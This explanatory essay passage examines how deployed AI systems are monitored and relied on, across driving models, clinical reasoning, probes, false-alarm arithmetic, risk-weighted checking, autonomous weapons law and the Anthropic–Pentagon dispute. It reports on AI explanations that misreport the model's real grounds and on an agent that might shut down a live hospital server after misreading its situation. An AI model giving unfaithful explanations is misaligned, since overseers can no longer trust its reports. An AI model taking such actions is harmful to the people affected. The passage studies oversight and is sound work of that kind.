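Blanking the cameras is a drastic change to compare against, however. The 19 per cent corresponds to a shift of about two metres at the end of the path, which matters a good deal on a road. A sensible driver would also ignore a false sentence if the road plainly contradicted it, so a weak effect isn't entirely a fault. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence when it gave models contradictory instructions to brake, turn or accelerate in the same scene. As long as the models had images or the car's recent movements, their paths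 were nearly identical.

Manalu and colleagues also report that Alpamayo-1.5 moved to the side it had named in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. They judged the side by where the path ended, which may be misleading on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a path that ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car had moved left, which matched its explanation. People compared 100 of the same model's explanations with its paths and found that 74 matched.

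Yu and colleagues built an automatic monitor for the mismatches. A second model takes the explanation, the planned path and the path's position in the lane, and checks whether the explanation and the path agree. The best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. But a mismatch is often harmless. When the same monitor was used to detect dangerous plans, it caught 7 of 9 but also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones, so only 28 per cent of its alarms were for dangerous plans. It caught 7 of another 15 dangerous plans that the researchers had picked from unusually hazardous scenes.

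The 100 explanations were those left after people rejected 50 others, mostly for misdescribing the scene, for example by describing the car as following a vehicle that was actually in the next lane. Nobody screens the explanations this way while the car is driving. If the car described an empty street and drove accordingly, it would pass the check even with a pedestrian in front of it, because the monitor compares the car's description with its plan, not with the street.

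Explanations in medicine can have a similar weakness. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) changed exam questions in clinically meaningful ways and gave them to 14 models. In 72.9 per cent of cases, the reasoning chain did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Corrupting the chain hardly affected accuracy either. Two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible after nearly all of these changes. But if an explanation reads the same with or without a new symptom, a doctor can't use it to check whether the model noticed the symptom.

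Developers may be able to narrow this gap. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a driving model trained with a reward for agreement among what it observed, wrote and did. The training made its reasoning more consistent, and the model also performed better in unfamiliar scenes.

### Reading internal states

Probes, like the one that recovered the Othello board, can also run alongside a deployed system. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) explains that their main advantage is that they need little extra computation, because they reuse numbers the network already computes. Developers already use them to detect misuse.

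*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a simple probe for a robot. Engineers record the network's internal states during successful and failed attempts at a task, and average each group. The difference between the averages is a direction w, and the probe scores a new state h by how far it lies in that direction:

score = w · h

A high probe score means that the robot's internal state resembles those from failed attempts, but the network may not represent the coming failure. If most failures happened in poor light, the probe may only be detecting darkness.

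Finding the right information inside a network does not show that the network uses it. The models that answered BLOCK, for example, still preferred the forbidden command. Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by altering its internal states in a laboratory beforehand, but they cannot do this safely in a moving car.

A probe can expose a dangerous conflict between what a network represents and what the system plans to do. Suppose a reliable probe finds that a driverless taxi's network represents a person close to the bumper, while the planned action is to drive off. The car should stop, even if no one can explain why the information failed to reach the planner. Finding nothing is much less informative, because the network may have no record of the person or may store it in a form the probe was not trained to read.

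Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which probes trained on one collection of maths problems were applied to another. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, ordinary probes scored 63.0 and an improved type scored 75.3. The improved type averaged 87.0 when trained on one set of trivia questions and applied to another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes usefully complement other detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks, but that both still have trouble when the data changes.

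*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows that harmless updates to the model can also change how often a probe raises false alarms, while hardly affecting its ability to rank dangerous inputs above safe ones. Suppose the scores of safe inputs follow a bell curve, and engineers set the threshold so that 1 per cent exceed it. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the ranking stays the same, but 3.4 per cent of safe inputs now trigger an alarm. Engineers can correct this fairly easily by running a trusted set of harmless inputs after each update and resetting the threshold. In the study, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to within a few per cent of its target.

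### Confidence and unfamiliar inputs

In 1983, the display at Serpukhov-15 showed the reliability of a false alarm as "highest". Modern networks also attach a confidence score to their answers, and engineers try to calibrate it so that answers with a score of 90 per cent are right about 90 per cent of the time.

A system can be very well calibrated without any predictive understanding. The program trained on the pneumonia records was perfectly calibrated for asthma patients in intensive care, but it would have been badly wrong about the same patients if they had been sent home.

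Calibration can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. A network that chooses between two labels often computes a score s and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

A common type of network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region the score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. If the input keeps moving along that line, away from the training data, it eventually enters a region it never leaves. Unless the score is flat there, it then rises or falls without limit. A score of 2 at the edge of the training data, for example, gives a confidence of 88 per cent. Further out, a score of 10 gives a confidence above 99.99 per cent, although the network has seen no examples there.

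Camera images can vary only so far in any direction, because brightness has a maximum. But the loss depends only on the training examples, so ordinary training does not push the network to be less confident on other inputs. Its confidence measures how clearly an input falls on one side of a learned boundary, not how much the network has learned about inputs of that kind.

Engineers can add a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs. One type learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary camera images, and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new image poorly. Yu and colleagues trained two versions on about 126,000 images and compared them with their own monitor. One version caught 3 of the 9 dangerous plans and the other caught none. These detectors measure how unusual a scene looks, which is a poor guide to whether the system can work out what to do in it. A car can plan something dangerous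 on an ordinary street, or drive safely past a strange carnival float.

Another type of check compares recent inputs as a group with earlier ones. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured the largest gap between the distribution of a classifier's latest 100 scores and a reference distribution. This detected 86.8 per cent of the changes he introduced, after an average delay of about 40 steps. His changes were mostly switches from harmless to harmful prompts, so the figure doesn't show how well the method detects a loss of accuracy. False alarms became 5.4 times as common with mixed, realistic traffic, unless he recalibrated the detector for it.

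Larger groups make a change easier to detect, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found with satellite pictures, but they take longer to collect. If forty people rang the ambulance service because of a chlorine leak, a detector with Leong's average delay would raise the alarm at about the fortieth call.

### One real alarm in a thousand

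Dangerous errors may be so rare that even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous misreadings and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of other decisions. If one decision in 100,000 contains a dangerous misreading, ten million decisions would give these results:

| | Decisions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misreading | 100 | 99 |
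| No dangerous misreading | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 100,098 |

Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms, about one in a thousand, are real. If a person spent 45 seconds on each alarm, as Project Maven operators reportedly did on each target, checking them all would take about 1,250 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

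The alarm is still informative, because a dangerous misreading is about a hundred times as likely after it as before. By the calculation that set the checkpoint gun's threshold, pausing is worthwhile if a missed misreading would do more than about a thousand times as much harm as a needless pause. Holding back a discharge letter for ten minutes probably meets that standard, but braking hard on a motorway may not, since it can cause a crash.

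A second monitor with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 9 per cent of the alarms raised by both would then be real. But two monitors that read the same chain of thought, or the same camera, are likely to make mistakes on the same cases.

### The person who receives the alarm

A human supervisor can draw on knowledge that the machine lacks, as Petrov did. But supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The Patriot crews' trust in their software is the best-documented case in the accident record. Explanations can add to this bias, and *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) warns that clinicians may trust advisory software too much when its explanations misreport the real grounds for its answers.

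False alarms encourage the opposite mistake, which is to ignore the monitor. A dispatcher who dismissed every alarm from the monitor in the table would be right about 99.9 per cent of them, but would miss all 99 of the dangerous misreadings it had caught. Even a diligent dispatcher could do this after learning from experience that the alarms were nearly always wrong.

Information that has not passed through the machine helps a supervisor check it. The captain of the *Sides* identified the Iranian airliner by testing how it reacted to his own radar, whereas the remote worker in Austin could only answer the question Waymo's software had sent. A service can also measure how much its supervisors contribute by slipping recorded calls with wrong priorities into training shifts and counting how many they correct. Without such a count, a high approval rate could mean either that the machine is usually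 right or that nobody is checking.

Time sets a harder limit. Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before it reached Elaine Herzberg, less time than a person needs to react. The driving model that Yu and colleagues studied can produce ten plans a second, so a supervisor who took 45 seconds to review one would be 450 plans behind. People can realistically review a decision to send a patient home, but in a car they can only take over or set limits in advance. OpenAI runs an automatic monitor on Astra whenever the model uses tools inside the company, and the monitor alerts staff who can stop the work. This may be quick enough for a long programming task, but would be too slow for a vehicle or a gun.

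### More checking for actions that cannot be undone

Since nobody can check everything closely, it makes sense to concentrate on decisions where a mistake would be serious. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose a way for software to do this for language-model agents. Before each action, it estimates the probability p that the action is wrong and the harm c that would follow, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses the type of check m with the lowest total cost:

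cost = γ<sub>m</sub>pc + λk<sub>m</sub> + μq<sub>m</sub>

Here γ<sub>m</sub> is the share of errors that the check fails to stop, k<sub>m</sub> is the computing it needs, and q<sub>m</sub> is the human effort it needs. The weights λ and μ convert computing and human effort into the same units as harm. The software can rehearse a reversible change in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage, and it can ask a person to approve a serious irreversible action.

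The table below applies the study's basic settings to three invented actions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. The option with the lowest loss is in bold.

| Action | Harm c | Act at once | Automatic check | Sandbox | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up free beds | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Change tomorrow's rota | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.062 | **0.048** | – |
| Cancel an ambulance | 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

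A rule based only on uncertainty would treat all three alike. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules in a simulation with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions each, repeated 20 times. Every rule used the same amount of computing, except where there were no checks.

| Rule for choosing what to check | Tasks with a seriously harmful error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 0% |
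| Most uncertain actions first | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Highest probability × harm first | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with automatic checks only | 15.5% | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from considering harm at all. Simply multiplying probability by harm prevented slightly more of the serious errors than CASEL did, but sent 45 per cent more actions to people. CASEL's advantage is that it interrupts people less, which matters if frequent interruptions make them careless. The last row shows how much CASEL benefited from having stronger checks available for risky actions. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each task a total risk budget, but this made the results worse because, once the budget had run out, the software put its effort into minor actions late in the task.

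The simulation doesn't show that the method would work in a hospital. Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval stops 96 per cent of errors, but nobody measured this, and automation bias could make the true figure much lower. The share of tasks with a serious error rose from 7.0 to 21.0 per cent when they halved the effectiveness of every check, and to 18.8 per cent when they instead halved the software's estimates of harm.

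Those estimates do not require the agent to understand what it is doing. People set a fixed severity rating for each tool in advance, and the software adjusts it for factors such as how many records an action affects. This is useful when the agent has misread its situation. An agent that mistakes a real hospital server for part of an exercise may see no harm in shutting it down, but if "shut down server" has a high rating, the software will still send the request to a person. The rating cannot help when a usually harmless action happens to be deadly, such as switching off a fan that someone is using to clear a gas leak. To catch that, a person or some part of the system has to work out what the fan is doing.

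## Can a system be relied on without settling whether it understands?

People already let machines act in emergencies without asking what the machines understand. An automated defibrillator measures the heart's electrical activity and delivers or recommends a shock if it detects a rhythm that a shock can stop. It has no information about who the patient is or what dying means, but a bystander with no medical training can use it to save a life.

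Some people conclude from such cases that only a machine's performance within stated limits matters. They argue that if it does the right thing often enough in the conditions it is meant for, whether it understands makes no difference to the patient, and that waiting for philosophers to agree would lead to deaths.

This argument supports reliance, which requires less than trust. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they had counted on his habits, not his good will. A patient who trusts her surgeon also expects him to notice if something unforeseen goes wrong and to care enough to act on it.

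Someone who only relies on a defibrillator has no grounds to feel betrayed by the device when it fails, but she may have good grounds to feel betrayed by the manufacturer if the company hid failures it had found in testing. So relying on a machine usually involves trusting the people who built it and reported how well it works.

### The aircraft that avoids the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a tight turn, lost their sense of which way is up, or concentrated too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilots' deaths, according to US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the company developed with the Air Force and NASA, compares the aircraft's movement and capabilities with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts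 an imminent crash, it waits until the last moment, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company still gave those totals in December 2026, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. All these figures come from the system's developers. The rescue counts also leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any needless pull-ups.

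Still, some of the rescues are hard to dispute. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* tells of an instructor who watched his student's F-16 dive, roll upright and climb away. At first he could not tell whether the software or the student had recovered the aircraft. The cockpit display recording later showed that the student had lost consciousness and the system had taken over. The student's survival did not depend on which of them had understood the danger.

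Auto GCAS, however, predicts where the aircraft is heading and acts to change the outcome, so it has a small world model and a little predictive understanding. The defibrillator only recognises rhythms, so it is a clearer example of a machine without understanding. Auto GCAS's world model still covers very little. Edwards Air Force Base explains that the system depends on GPS and stored terrain data. It cannot prevent a collision with another aircraft, so the developers built a separate system for that.

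The designers also gave it rules for when to do nothing. An introduction to these systems by the FAA VAIL Project calls "Do No Harm" the most important requirement. If the software cannot verify the sensor readings that show which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull-up in the wrong direction would fly the aircraft into the ground. Another requirement prevents it from interfering when no collision is imminent. Switching off is usually harmless because a conscious pilot is flying, but a driverless car has no driver to take over.

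### Waymo's injury figures

Driving through a city is a far more open-ended task than avoiding a hillside, and the case for relying on driverless cars is mostly statistical. This table gives more of Waymo's comparison with human drivers over its 271.3 million driverless miles. The last column is a rough calculation from the counts and treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
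|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller improvement in rear-end crashes is unsurprising, since the figures count crashes regardless of fault and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

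These intervals do not cover errors in the comparison. Waymo did the analysis, though it has published the method in peer-reviewed papers and anyone can download the data. The company takes the human rates from police records and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries of any kind, it also allows for crashes that are not reported to the police, which by a federal estimate are 32 per cent of human injury crashes. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but even without the correction, Waymo's rate would be about 74 per cent lower than the human one.

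The American insurers' research institute, whose independent study also favoured Waymo, had to judge which crashes to count. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the researchers reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles and estimated that an ordinary person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police. By this standard, Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses count different crashes in different years, so they do not contradict each other, but the size of the benefit depends on which crashes one counts.

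TechSpot reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the insurers' study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes do less harm, which limits the comparison. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This makes it a low standard for a new driver, but a fair one for judging how a city's injury rate changes when Waymo's cars replace ordinary traffic.

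Researchers could make these calculations only because Waymo discloses how far its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. Other operators don't have to disclose this, so outsiders can't work out comparable rates for them. Another company's driverless taxi may be just as safe, but its passengers have much less reason to think so.

### When the conditions change

Reliability figures apply only to conditions like those in which they were measured. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow, so its crash record doesn't show how well its cars drive in snow. Quartz (2026) notes a related complaint from analysts, that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no Waymo crashes related to freeway construction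 in Phoenix, according to the Arizona news report *Data*. The company evidently did not think a good overall record was enough to justify continuing the freeway service.

People who think understanding matters argue that we rely on it when conditions change. Colleagues would let a surgeon operate during an earthquake without first measuring how she performs in one, because they expect her to work out what a loss of power means for her patient.

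A simple calculation shows how much can depend on this. Let u be the share of uses that fall outside the measured conditions, p the failure rate inside them and q the failure rate outside. The overall failure rate is then

(1 − u)p + uq

Suppose a machine fails once in a million uses under measured conditions and half the time outside them, and one use in ten thousand falls outside them. In a million uses it will fail about 51 times, and about 50 of those failures will occur in the hundred uses outside the measured conditions. Making it ten times as reliable under the measured conditions would prevent about one failure.

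Engineers can reduce the other fifty in two ways. They can try to build a machine that copes with unfamiliar cases, and predictive understanding would help with that. Or they can stop the machine from acting in those cases, as the designers of Auto GCAS did. Stopping the machine works only if something can detect that the conditions have changed and if doing nothing is reasonably safe.

The argument for reliance is strongest when the task is narrow and people can correct a mistake. A defibrillator deals with a few heart rhythms, and it can check again if the first shock fails. Hospital software that schedules routine check-ups has a broader task, but a clerk can move an appointment. Confidence in such systems can grow with their record, and it would be unreasonable to withhold them just because nobody can say what they understand.

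The argument is much weaker for a weapon that searches for people in a city. The task has few natural limits, nobody can reverse a death, and an enemy who learns what the weapon looks for will change his appearance or put civilians in its way, which gives him some control over u in the formula. The same software might be acceptable on a ship in open water if it fired only at incoming missiles. Even there, somebody has to make sure no airliners are crossing the area, as the *Vincennes* case showed.

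That case also shows that understanding does not make people a safe fallback for everything a machine cannot do. Critics of relying on the machine have to show that people do better than it does in unfamiliar conditions, and performance in those conditions is as hard to measure for people as for machines.

### What weapons law requires

The laws of war impose duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks, whether or not the weapon understands what it is doing. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, but they are difficult to apply because whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

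Distinction requires more than recognising shapes. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding sheep, or a soldier who is trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking the last two. Proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians, depends on facts that can change quickly. Suppose a commander activates a weapon against tanks, having judged the attack proportionate because no civilians are on the road. If refugees arrive an hour later, that judgement no longer holds, and either the weapon must detect the change and hold its fire or somebody must be able to stop it.

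Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules. When reviewers assess a rifle, they can examine the weapon and leave the choice of target to the soldier's training. With an autonomous weapon, part of that choice is in the software, so they also need evidence of how the weapon behaves in the places where the army plans to use it.

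The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Testers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. The weapon should also keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them, with exceptions for some human-supervised defensive systems.

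The directive calls for human judgement but does not specify how much is "appropriate", and a commander could exercise it by choosing when and where to switch the weapon on. Heller would find this reasonable, since he prefers certifying a weapon in advance to supervising every attack. Heyns would not find it sufficient, because he wanted a person to make a fresh decision about each death.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons is a reliability standard that better engineering could in principle satisfy, but the ban on targeting people would apply however accurate the weapons became. For the remaining weapons,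 the Red Cross proposed in 2021 to limit the kinds of target, the area and length of operation, and the presence of civilians. These limits would keep the weapons closer to tested conditions, which the argument for reliance also requires.

Governments have not agreed to such a treaty. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted countries to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so one objection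 can block a decision.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. Both descriptions are accurate. The experts now have a mandate to write rules, but until at least 2028, only the general laws of war and each country's own policies will probably limit these weapons.

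### What a safety case must argue

Engineers have a more systematic way to justify relying on a dangerous system. Before it releases new software, Waymo prepares a safety case, a formal explanation of how it determined that the system can drive on public roads without a human driver. The case must describe the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. It must also show that no unreasonable risk remains.

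Britain's defence standard 00-56 defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The argument matters as much as the evidence, because test results alone don't show why those were the right tests to run.

An ambulance service that wanted to use a triage model might start with the claim that the model will not expose callers in its city to unreasonable risk. To support this, it would have to argue at least the following:

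- The service has identified the ways in which a wrong priority could kill someone.
- On the kinds of call it has tested, the model gives a low priority to fewer than 1 in 1,000 life-threatening cases.
- Calls of other kinds go to a human dispatcher.
- Dispatchers have the time and information to correct the model's mistakes.
- The service will repeat the tests after every update, and will stop using the model if its error rate rises.

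Trials without a failure can support the second claim, within the statistical limits for rare events. The third is harder to support. After a chlorine leak, each call may look ordinary on its own, and the software may not pass any of them to a dispatcher. The service would then have to argue that the model can cope with calls unlike those in the tests, so its safety argument would have to address predictive understanding. The service can leave aside felt understanding, and also moral understanding unless it has to predict what the model will do when its instructions conflict with saving a patient's life.

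People can also use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, and that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A good safety case therefore needs readers who are free to reject it and have no stake in the launch date.

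### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a 2026 dispute over a contract worth up to $200 million, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide whether a language model is reliable enough for a weapon. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

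Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because of their present unreliability, not in principle. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's frontier systems are "not reliable enough" to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, the weapons cannot be counted on to exercise the judgement that trained troops do. Nor did the company object to military work in general. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reporting in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

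Amodei's claim is about performance and judgement, so whether Claude has experiences does not affect whether it is true. Unlike the argument that machines cannot kill for the right reasons, it could become outdated if results improve. Amodei gave no failure rate and did not say how reliable would be enough, so his statement alone is neither a safety case nor a case against one. Shang and colleagues found that frontier models made unsafe choices, which lends the claim some support, but they did not compare the models with soldiers.

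The Pentagon's position was consistent with all of this. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, it held that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how. This position has some merit, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer for how they wage war. The department also has its own directive, tests and legal reviews, which are supposed to keep unreliable weapons out of service. But a developer may know of failures that the customer's tests would miss, and a customer who wants a weapon quickly has a reason to test it less thoroughly. A sound safety case would need both the developer's knowledge of the model and the military's knowledge of the battlefield.

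After negotiations failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier. She found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than "any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model".

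The other case concerned a separate rule on supply-chain risks, and Anthropic lost it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the rule depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon was thus worried about reliability too, but it feared that Claude would not follow instructions, whereas Amodei feared that Claude would attack the wrong people.

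The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering all its options, including further review.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Deciding that would require a more specific question, such as whether a particular version can select armoured vehicles in a particular area for two hours without a person's approval. The two sides would also have to agree on an acceptable rate of attacks on the wrong target and on who runs the trials.
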